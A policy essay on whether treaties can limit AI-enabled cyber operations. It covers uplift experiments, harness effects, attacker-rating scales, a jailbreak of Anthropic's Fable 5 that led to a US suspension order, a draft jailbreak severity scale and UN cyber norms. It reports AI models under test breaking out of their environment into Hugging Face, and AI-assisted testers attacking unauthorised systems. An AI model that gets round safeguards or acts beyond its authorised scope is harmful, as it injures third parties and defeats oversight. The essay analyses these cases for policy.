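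AI companies are better placed than outside inspectors to detect large campaigns. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, a pattern that no single request would have revealed. It then spent ten days tracing the operation and closing the accounts. An agreement could oblige companies to look for such patterns and report them, which would make large campaigns through commercial services riskier. But the NCSC says the agents behind the recent British incidents ran on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, who hide the real customer from the company. A government that runs its own model on its own chips has no outside company watching it.

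A cap in dollars, chips or tokens would also permit more attacks each year unless the parties kept lowering it. AISI expects higher budgets to become more affordable as token prices fall, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

A declaration of total chips could still help rule out a mass campaign by a state that had very few and could not rent more. It would rule out almost nothing for the United States and China, because their ordinary commercial capacity is already far more than any of these campaigns would need.

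## Should an agreement rate the attacker instead of the weapon?

Inspectors who count chips can estimate how many attacks a state could run, but not how good its attackers are. Governments and researchers have graded attackers for years by their skill, staff and money. Grading the team has some appeal for an agreement because the grade should hold across more targets, and for longer, than a grade for any of the team's tools. An exploit may stop working overnight, but the team that wrote it can usually write another, and a skilled team adapts to different networks.

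### Three ways to grade attackers

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, sorted cyber attackers into six tiers in its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit publicly known flaws, using other people's tools in tier I and their own in tier II. Attackers in tiers III and IV find unknown flaws. Tiers V and VI are states that create flaws, for example by tampering with a commercial product during its design or manufacture. A tier VI state can also combine cyberattacks with its other military and intelligence capabilities.

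The Pentagon wanted these tiers so that it could decide which threats its own systems had to survive, and it could assign states to them from secret intelligence without asking those states. In a treaty, each state would have to agree to its own rating. No government is likely to accept tier V, because that would mean admitting that it plants flaws in products that other countries buy.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale in a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale gives figures for people, time and money.

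| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the best state agencies | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

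The scale grades operations, so a state has no fixed level. The same agency might run a level 4 operation against one target and a level 5 operation against another that its leaders care about more. States already publish some figures on military staff and budgets, so they might find this scale easier to accept than the Pentagon's. The figures would be hard to check because attack teams are easy to hide.

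National rankings cover whole countries. The 2020 *National Cyber Power Index*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, scored 30 countries on seven objectives, which included domestic surveillance and setting technical standards as well as attack:

score = average over the seven objectives of (intent × capability)

The researchers relied on public information for both factors. A state with a capability of 0.8 and an apparent intent of 0.5 scores 0.4 on an objective, and it could halve that score by publishing a more peaceful strategy. Rankings also differ. Israel was outside Harvard's top ten, but in 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, put it in the second of three tiers, alongside Britain and China. Harvard ranked Japan ninth, while the institute put it in the bottom tier.

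If a treaty tied its limits to such a ranking, states would dispute their places in it. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain and the United States each, and Japan later left the naval treaties. A limit on skill would also be harder to comply with than a limit on tonnage, because a state can scrap ships but cannot make its staff forget what they know.

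### Skill for rent

All three scales assume that an attacker's abilities depend on its staff and money. That was never quite true, since the attackers behind WannaCry, for example, used an exploit that came from the NSA. AI agents weaken the assumption further, because an agent can carry out much of an operation, whereas an exploit takes advantage of only one flaw.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that fairly unsophisticated attackers can now rent a capable model to do work that once needed teams of experienced operators. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168, so RAND's budget for an amateur would cover about six such attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, but nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model.

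Attackers can also download a ready-made harness, or toolkit. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber agency, has responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA named four toolkits and said they let hackers attack faster and in more ways. As in Britain, they seem mostly to make familiar attacks easier, since CISA says organisations still need the same protections as before.

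AI therefore probably disrupts the lower levels of these scales more than the upper ones. An AI agent may let an amateur perform like a professional, but it does not give anyone a spy in a chip factory or the legal power to tap a country's telephone network.

### How much does AI add?

Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it:

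uplift = result with AI − result without AI

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes uplift from autonomy, where the AI is the main operator and carries out the attack from start to finish.

To measure uplift, researchers give AI to some participants and withhold it from others. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. The trial focused on attackers below expert level. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. But when RAND looked at the AI available in April 2026, it concluded that offensive capabilities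 had become much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

A later experiment found a large effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a network. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use an AI agent, the harness Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of the network. Experts scored each demonstrated weakness from one to eight points for severity. The team also ran the agent once without a human.

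| Measure | Without AI | With AI | With AI divided by without | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | 4.3 | – |
| Mean number of weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 22 |
| Participants who got results on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4.3 | None |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 0.9 | – |

The participant with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the benefit was real and widespread. Its size depends on the measure, though. The median rose by a larger factor than the mean, as one would expect if AI mainly helps weaker attackers, and the best result came from someone working without AI. The two experiments used different participants, tasks and AI systems, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between their results comes from better AI.

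The agent alone scored higher than the average participant with AI, but it never got into the internal network. Among people, 15 per cent got in without AI and 65 per cent got in with it. Adding the separate success rates for people and the agent, 15 per cent and zero, accounts for only 15 of those 65 percentage points. The other 50 come from the combination and cannot be assigned to the person or the model alone. The 50-point figure is rough, because one failed run does not prove that the agent would always fail.

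Using AI also made people less careful about what they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI tested systems outside the authorised area, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts, and the group without it made eight.

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company nobody had chosen as a target. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who relaxed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". A rating of attackers would have missed this risk because OpenAI was not trying to attack anyone.

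### Which attacker?

Uplift depends on who receives the help. An expert may need an AI model only to work faster, while a beginner may need it for every step. Developers' safety policies often describe the attacker only vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the policies of 12 developers and found that some descriptions were as brief as "low-skilled actor", while others specified education, time and budget.

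Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker by six attributes before they test a model, especially if they plan to publish its weights. One example is a criminal group of five people who want money quickly.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts | Extends what is possible | Builds workflows around models |
| Knowledge of hacking | None | Mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
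| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | A few people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available | Large, permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One day to one week |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so the scheme allows 5^5 × 4 = 12,500 different profiles. It has no formula for ranking them, so an actor with more money and one with more knowledge have different profiles, and neither ranks higher. Zhang intended this, because the scheme is meant to make two tests comparable by stating which attacker each one assumes. Combining the six tiers into one number would require choosing weights, as Booz Allen did for its Cyber Weapon Index.

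Even assigning the tiers takes judgement. Zhang says the criminal group rents its infrastructure, but puts it in a tier for groups that own and control their equipment. Zhang also describes the group as having "intermediate" fluency with AI, but places it one tier above Intermediate. The slips are small and the scheme is useful, but Zhang was grading an imaginary group and had no reason to bias the answer. A government grading a rival's hackers would have incomplete information and a strong interest in the result.

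### Nine flaws or none

A rating of the attacker also has to account for the harness. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a system's success came from its AI model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and built a pipeline around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The pipeline searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program inputs the team prepared by hand, and detected crashes.

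The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The team then removed the handcrafted parts and scored only the model's own work. The model did not crash the program with any of the nine flaws. It identified the right line of code for two and the type of flaw for one.

An inspector who tested only the model would have rated it almost harmless, and one who credited it with finding all nine flaws would have been just as wrong. But the experiment used one planted target, and the team had refined the pipeline against those same nine flaws through five versions. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is almost entirely a product of that refinement and is little guide to results on other software. Conventional analysis accounted for nearly all of the result, and another component had also found the one flaw credited to the model in the full pipeline. The experiment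 is therefore good evidence that a score can credit the wrong component, but weak evidence about what a harness can add to a capable model.

For capable models, Riegler and colleagues point to a separate project, AgentFlow. Success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked harnesses running the same model. AgentFlow also searched for better harnesses automatically. It found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, using an open-weight model and 192 chips for seven days. Two of them let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The browser's maker confirmed all ten.

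If a harness can quadruple a model's success rate, a rating of the model holds, at best, only for the harnesses that testers tried. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and a harness uses none. Riegler and colleagues argue that the person who assembles a harness therefore has no clear place in current regulation, although that person may be the one who makes the model dangerous.

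### Two models suspended for 18 days

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models, and the dispute that followed was largely about uplift. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

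On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

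Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight of the other models tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quoted a critic who thought the jailbreak was the ordinary work of finding and fixing flaws, not a bypass.

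By this measure the jailbreak added nothing. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had two new products to defend. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Officials could reasonably have judged the jailbreak against what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Someone had got past a safeguard on the same model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards, and another technique might have got further. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguard to block some harmless requests as well, and that the jailbreak had reached only those.

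Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Lifting the controls settled the dispute about access, but Anthropic and the government still had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is.

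### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Two days later Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
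- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the first score is 0, the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

Each level is meant to be "several times" more serious than the one below. If that means three times, level 4 is 27 times as serious as level 1. If it means five, level 4 is 125 times as serious. The scale can therefore rank jailbreaks, but it does not provide the ratios that made megatons useful to negotiators.

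The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, because no other tool could find it. It would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A changing baseline improves on the CVSS base score, which stays the same even after everyone has installed the fix.

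In a treaty, however, a moving baseline could hide growing danger. Suppose a beginner can complete 10 per cent of a set of attacks with public tools and 50 per cent with a new model, an uplift of 40 percentage points. If free models also let the beginner complete 50 per cent a year later, the model's uplift falls to zero, although the beginner is just as capable and many more people can now do the same. A limit on uplift would also bind the first company to reach a given capability and exempt all those that caught up with it. The best open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up.

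This is less of a problem for the scale's intended use. A company deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak needs to know whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, because if they could, the fix would not deprive them of anything.

### Could two states check a combined rating?

The evidence favours rating the model, harness and operator together, since each can change the result severalfold. For a state's own secret attack teams, such a rating would be almost impossible to verify. The state would choose the operators for the test, and they would have good reason to do badly. It could also show inspectors a mediocre harness and keep a better one hidden, because a harness is software that programmers can copy in seconds or rewrite the day after the inspection. Showing the real harness would reveal the state's methods, much as showing an exploit reveals the flaw it uses.

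Honest cooperation would not fully solve this, because even a developer's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Riegler and colleagues see this as an argument both for restricting access to powerful models and for letting independent testers examine them. They propose a duty to test for those who publish or rely on capability figures, and do not expect attackers to comply.

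Published models are more promising because rival governments can download the same weights without either revealing a secret. They could agree on an attacker profile of the kind Zhang describes, a public harness and a test network, then each run the experiment with its own participants and compare results. The results could show both governments how much a particular model helps a particular kind of criminal. The study by Yu and colleagues took 320 hours of participants' time and 40,000 yuan (a few thousand dollars) in payments to them, not counting the work of building the network and grading the findings.

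The answer would soon go out of date. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and by June RAND reported that newer AI had changed the situation. A better harness could have the same effect without a new model, so the governments would have to repeat the test regularly and treat each result as a minimum. The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release, which is fast enough, but those two governments are allies and were testing a Chinese company's model.

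## If capability cannot be measured, can agreements limit conduct?

An agreement can also limit what states do with weapons without rating the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let states keep making and storing it, so nobody had to compare one state's gas with another's. A similar cyber agreement would prohibit particular acts, such as cutting off a town's water, without restricting exploits, AI models or hacking teams. Most of what states have agreed about cyber operations since 2015 takes this form.

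### From tools to acts

Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, interviewed experts about why a conventional treaty is so difficult. The obstacles they report include fast-changing technology, the difficulty of verification, the lack of a clear definition of a cyber weapon, and the difficulty of attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). Another is the role of private companies, whose cooperation any agreement would need. A summary from ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil works, also lists a lack of political will.

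The interviews drew on a comparison with chemical weapons, which posed a similar problem for negotiators. Chlorine purifies water and can also kill soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore defines chemical weapons by their purpose, covering any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted use. One expert whom Reinhold and colleagues quote wanted the same approach for cyberspace, with "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Another thought that the states with serious capabilities could realistically agree on which targets were acceptable. *Don’t sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they’re used* (Pleil, 2024) concluded that agreements should ban certain malicious acts, because such a ban can still apply when the software changes.

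A rule on cyber conduct is harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. One expert said that a military chemical programme needs large plants and hundreds or thousands of tons of material, while a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". Inspectors can visit a chemical plant before anyone uses the gas, but with a cyber rule there may be nothing to check until somebody breaks it. The victim then has to identify the attacker. Another expert said that verification would require a "globally recognized attribution mechanism", which does not exist.

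Limiting acts rather than tools avoids one old objection. Lin argued in Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* that spying and sabotage start with the same kind of break-in, so a limit on destructive tools would also limit espionage, which no government would give up. A ban on causing damage would still let spies break in and read, but it would also let intruders keep access to a power company's network for years. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. A ban on damage would not have applied to them as long as they disrupted nothing.

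### The eleven norms

The main text is the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus. It recommends eleven voluntary norms. In short, states should:

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices
- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution
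- not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
- help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use
- respect human rights, including privacy and free expression
- not damage critical infrastructure
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack
- safeguard the supply chain and try to stop malicious tools from spreading
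- encourage people to report vulnerabilities and share fixes
- not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own to attack

Two of these still concern tools. Keeping a stock of zero-days, for instance, is hard to reconcile with the norm on reporting vulnerabilities. The norm on infrastructure comes closest to prohibiting attacks. It covers activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public, but only if the activity also breaches the state's obligations under international law. The report says elsewhere that norms do not seek to prohibit otherwise lawful action, so a lawful wartime strike on a power station would not breach this one. The word "intentionally" also lets the makers of a worm such as NotPetya argue that the norm does not cover damage to ports and hospitals they did not target.

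The text does not define critical infrastructure either. The report invites states to publish the categories they consider critical. Ten years later, the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) still called deciding what is critical each state's prerogative. An attacker who wanted to comply might not know which networks the victim considers critical.

### Where measurement comes back

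The infrastructure norm depends on international law, so applying it requires deciding what the law forbids. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states and allows self-defence against an armed attack, but it dates from 1945 and does not define either term for computers. The usual guide is the *Tallinn Manual*, written by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Its second edition, from 2017, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. The manual does not bind any state. It lists eight factors that governments are likely to consider, the most important of which is severity.

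Suppose a military hacking unit opens the circuit breakers on a neighbouring country's grid one January, in peacetime, and cuts power to a million people. In one version, engineers close the breakers by hand and restore power in three hours. In the other, large transformers burn out and the power stays off for three weeks.

| Factor | Three-hour outage | Three-week outage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Inconvenience, perhaps a few injuries | Deaths from cold, wrecked equipment |
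| Immediacy | Effects within minutes | Effects within minutes, deaths over days |
| Directness | The commands cut the power | The same, but deaths also depend on heating and shelter |
| Invasiveness | Deep inside a protected control network | The same |
| Measurability of effects | Customers and hours | Also deaths and repair costs |
| Military character | No accompanying military operation | The same |
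| State involvement | A military unit | The same |
| Presumptive legality (whether states generally accept such acts, as they do spying) | No | No |

The first outage comes to 3 million person-hours without power and the second to 504 million, 168 times as many. Most governments would probably call the second a use of force, and many would call it an armed attack. They could disagree about the first for years, because the manual sets no threshold in hours, deaths or dollars for either category.

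Yet the attackers may have sent the same commands in both versions. The versions differ in whether the engineers could work the breakers by hand, whether protective relays saved the transformers, and whether the company had spares. The legal label, like the damage, depends on the target. One of the eight factors is how well the effects can be measured, and cyber operations are weakest on that factor.

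Still, this is easier than rating a tool, because the victim can measure it afterwards from its own records and nobody has to reveal an exploit. The measurement can also be less precise. Estimates of NotPetya's cost differ by a factor of two or more, but nearly all are in the billions, so the disagreement would matter only if the legal threshold fell between them. However, the victim has a motive to exaggerate, and an attacker who knows roughly where the threshold is can stay under it by causing a series of short outages, much as navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit.

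In an armed conflict, the attacker also has to make a forecast. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Say the same grid supplies an air-defence headquarters. A planner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of the long outage, which would kill 400 people, and otherwise expects no deaths. The expected toll is

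0.05 × 400 = 20 deaths

If the chance of a long outage is 1 per cent, the figure is 4, and if it is 20 per cent, the figure is 80. The planner's estimate depends on relays and spare parts in another country, and the law sets no ratio for weighing civilian deaths against a disabled headquarters. Lawyers also disagree about what to count. Most of the manual's experts would treat lost function as damage only if restoring it meant replacing physical parts, so on that view a blackout that hurts nobody and that engineers end by hand might not count.

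After an attack, outside investigators can find out how many people died, but they can't find out how many deaths the planner reasonably expected unless the attacking state opens its files, which will seldom happen.

### Did the US-China pledge work?

The best-known test of a conduct rule was the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi. They promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The G20 leaders endorsed a similar rule two months later.

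In 2016 the American security firm FireEye, which was tracking 72 groups it believed to be Chinese, reported that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the voluntary pledge and soon after US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. FireEye also credited a reorganisation of China's armed forces and public exposure of the hackers, and treated the pledge as one development among several. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so it could have mistaken stealthier hacking for a decline.

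The count also didn't quite match what the pledge prohibited, because a victim can see that files were taken but not whether they went to an intelligence agency or a competitor. Plans for a jet engine are useful to both. To prove that the pledge had been broken, investigators would have to trace the files to a company and show that the government intended the company to have them.

Any effect the pledge had did not last, according to the United States. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, over a campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. China denied the accusations. At most, the pledge probably reinforced a decline that had other causes, and did so for perhaps two years.

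### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the new norms, which 20 experts, including one from Russia, had agreed. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with this attack, the blackout in Kyiv the following year, and NotPetya.

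Other states have also targeted infrastructure. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The United States linked them to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and sanctioned six officials. At the UN working group, a speaker from the German Council on Foreign Relations described a "huge gap" in implementing the norms on critical infrastructure, according to a UN transcript.

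These cases prove that the norms do not stop a determined state, especially one already at war with its victim, but they leave unknown how many attacks would have happened without the norms. The major powers have not blacked out each other's cities in peacetime, although fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the voluntary norms do.

Pleil grants that states often violate the norms, but argues that attribution, which experts once considered too complex, is now increasingly feasible and could support sanctions on those who use cyber weapons. Two cases give her argument some support. In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions, including on a Russian military intelligence unit for NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. In May 2022 the EU, the United States and Britain blamed Russia for disabling the satellite company Viasat's modems an hour before the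 invasion of Ukraine. The EU said that Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. An agreed norm makes it easier for governments to join such a statement, because they don't first have to debate whether the act was wrong.

However, the norms are more useful to accusers than to victims. The EU's sanctions came three years after NotPetya and did not prevent the attack on Viasat. Each government also still decides for itself who carried out an attack. The 2015 report warned that tracing an attack to a state's territory or networks may not be enough to blame that state. To convince a sceptical government, an accuser might have to reveal how it got its evidence, and so lose the source. Allies tend to need less convincing, so the coalitions that back an accusation consist mostly of the accuser's allies.

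### A permanent forum

The UN working group that had discussed these questions since 2021 adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report reaffirmed the eleven norms as voluntary and added no binding ones. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, calls the consensus a significant breakthrough given how deeply the states disagreed, but says they weakened the language on putting the norms into practice.

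The states also agreed to replace the series of temporary groups with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* describes it as a single forum with a yearly plenary session and thematic groups that meet alongside it. Rupp (2026), in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, calls it a compromise with many open questions.

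The Global Mechanism has spent much of its first year on procedure. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the most contested question at the organisational session in March 2026 was who would appoint the leaders of the two thematic groups. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, has since named Australia and Egypt to lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on building states' defensive capacities. At the first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July, Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that the member states should have chosen the leaders. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, also records disputes over which outside organisations may attend. NAIIS's *Substantive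 work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements.

The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They are likely to discuss AI. In July several delegations described it as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically and lets attackers with fewer resources do more, though others asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. The old working group had no mandate to address AI, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* predicts that the new forum will address it, partly because López also co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

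### What could anyone observe about an AI attack?

Scientists have already proposed rules for such talks. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and drew up red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able, on its own, to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

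The words "be able to" turn both rules into limits on capability. An inspector would have to show that a model cannot do these things, and no test score can prove that. A rule that no state may let an AI system do them would limit conduct instead, and the parties could look for breaches. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes verification as observing, counting or monitoring specific actions, so each rule needs an action that somebody can see.

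One possible agreement would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command, the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons and learn of an incoming strike. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had already proposed that nuclear states agree not to break into each other's nuclear systems. The United States and China said in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement concerns each state's own systems, not attacks on the other's.

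Such a ban would not require measuring damage, since a single intrusion would violate it. It would have to cover spying too, because a state that finds an intruder in its warning system cannot safely wait to see what the payload does. Limiting the ban to "autonomous" intrusions would weaken it, because the victim might notice activity too fast for a human but could not tell whether an officer had approved each step. Anthropic could estimate the AI's share of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. A ban on all intrusion, by people or AI, would be easier to judge. Even then, the victim might keep a breach secret to avoid revealing a weakness in its deterrent. Some satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would be tempted to target them in a conventional war.

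A ban on releasing self-spreading agents looks more promising. These AI programs would choose new victims and copy themselves from network to network, as a worm does, but could adapt to what they find. Copies would turn up on strangers' computers in many countries, and security companies could capture and compare them, as they did with WannaCry and NotPetya. No one would have to estimate the damage or inspect a laboratory. The drafters would still have to decide what counts as a copy. The largest open-weight models take up more than a terabyte, so an agent would struggle to copy one to each new network, but a small program could spread by itself and query a model running elsewhere. The ban would also not cover an agent that attacks 10,000 networks from one data centre without copying itself. And investigators might not be able to tell from the captured copies who released them. Reinhold and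 Reuter (2022) warned in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* that autonomous decisions in cyber weapons would make attribution harder.

### What the human told the machine

A rule could also require a human to choose the target. The relevant conduct is then the instruction the human gives the agent. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) propose a scale for such instructions in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*.

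| Level | What the human specifies | What the AI system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Nothing |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The exact technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A site or class of targets | Which machines to attack, and how |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution |

The scale was developed for a problem in the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, taking a direct part means causing harm in one step or playing an integral part in a concrete, coordinated operation. A volunteer who launches an attack script at an army's computers clearly qualifies. A volunteer who gives an agent a goal and then leaves it to run may not, because the agent makes the decisions that lead to the harm hours or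 days later. A worm also acts after its author has left, but it follows decisions the author wrote into it. Saito and colleagues conclude that the guidance would by default classify the second volunteer with weapons manufacturers, even though that volunteer deliberately attacked a military target.

Grading an instruction is simpler than grading a model, but it still takes judgement. Saito and colleagues place their example, an order to exploit weaknesses in the network of one Russian military logistics provider, at level 5. Because the order names the organisation, another assessor could reasonably put it at level 4. An operator could also split a broad goal into a series of requests that each look narrow.

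The victim cannot see the instruction. Saito and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud platforms record the level whenever a customer deploys an agent. They admit that platforms have little reason to do so, since keeping the records would cost money and might create legal liability, but would bring in no revenue. The records would also not cover a military with its own chips, or people who run agents on their own computers, as Saito and colleagues expect volunteer hackers to do.
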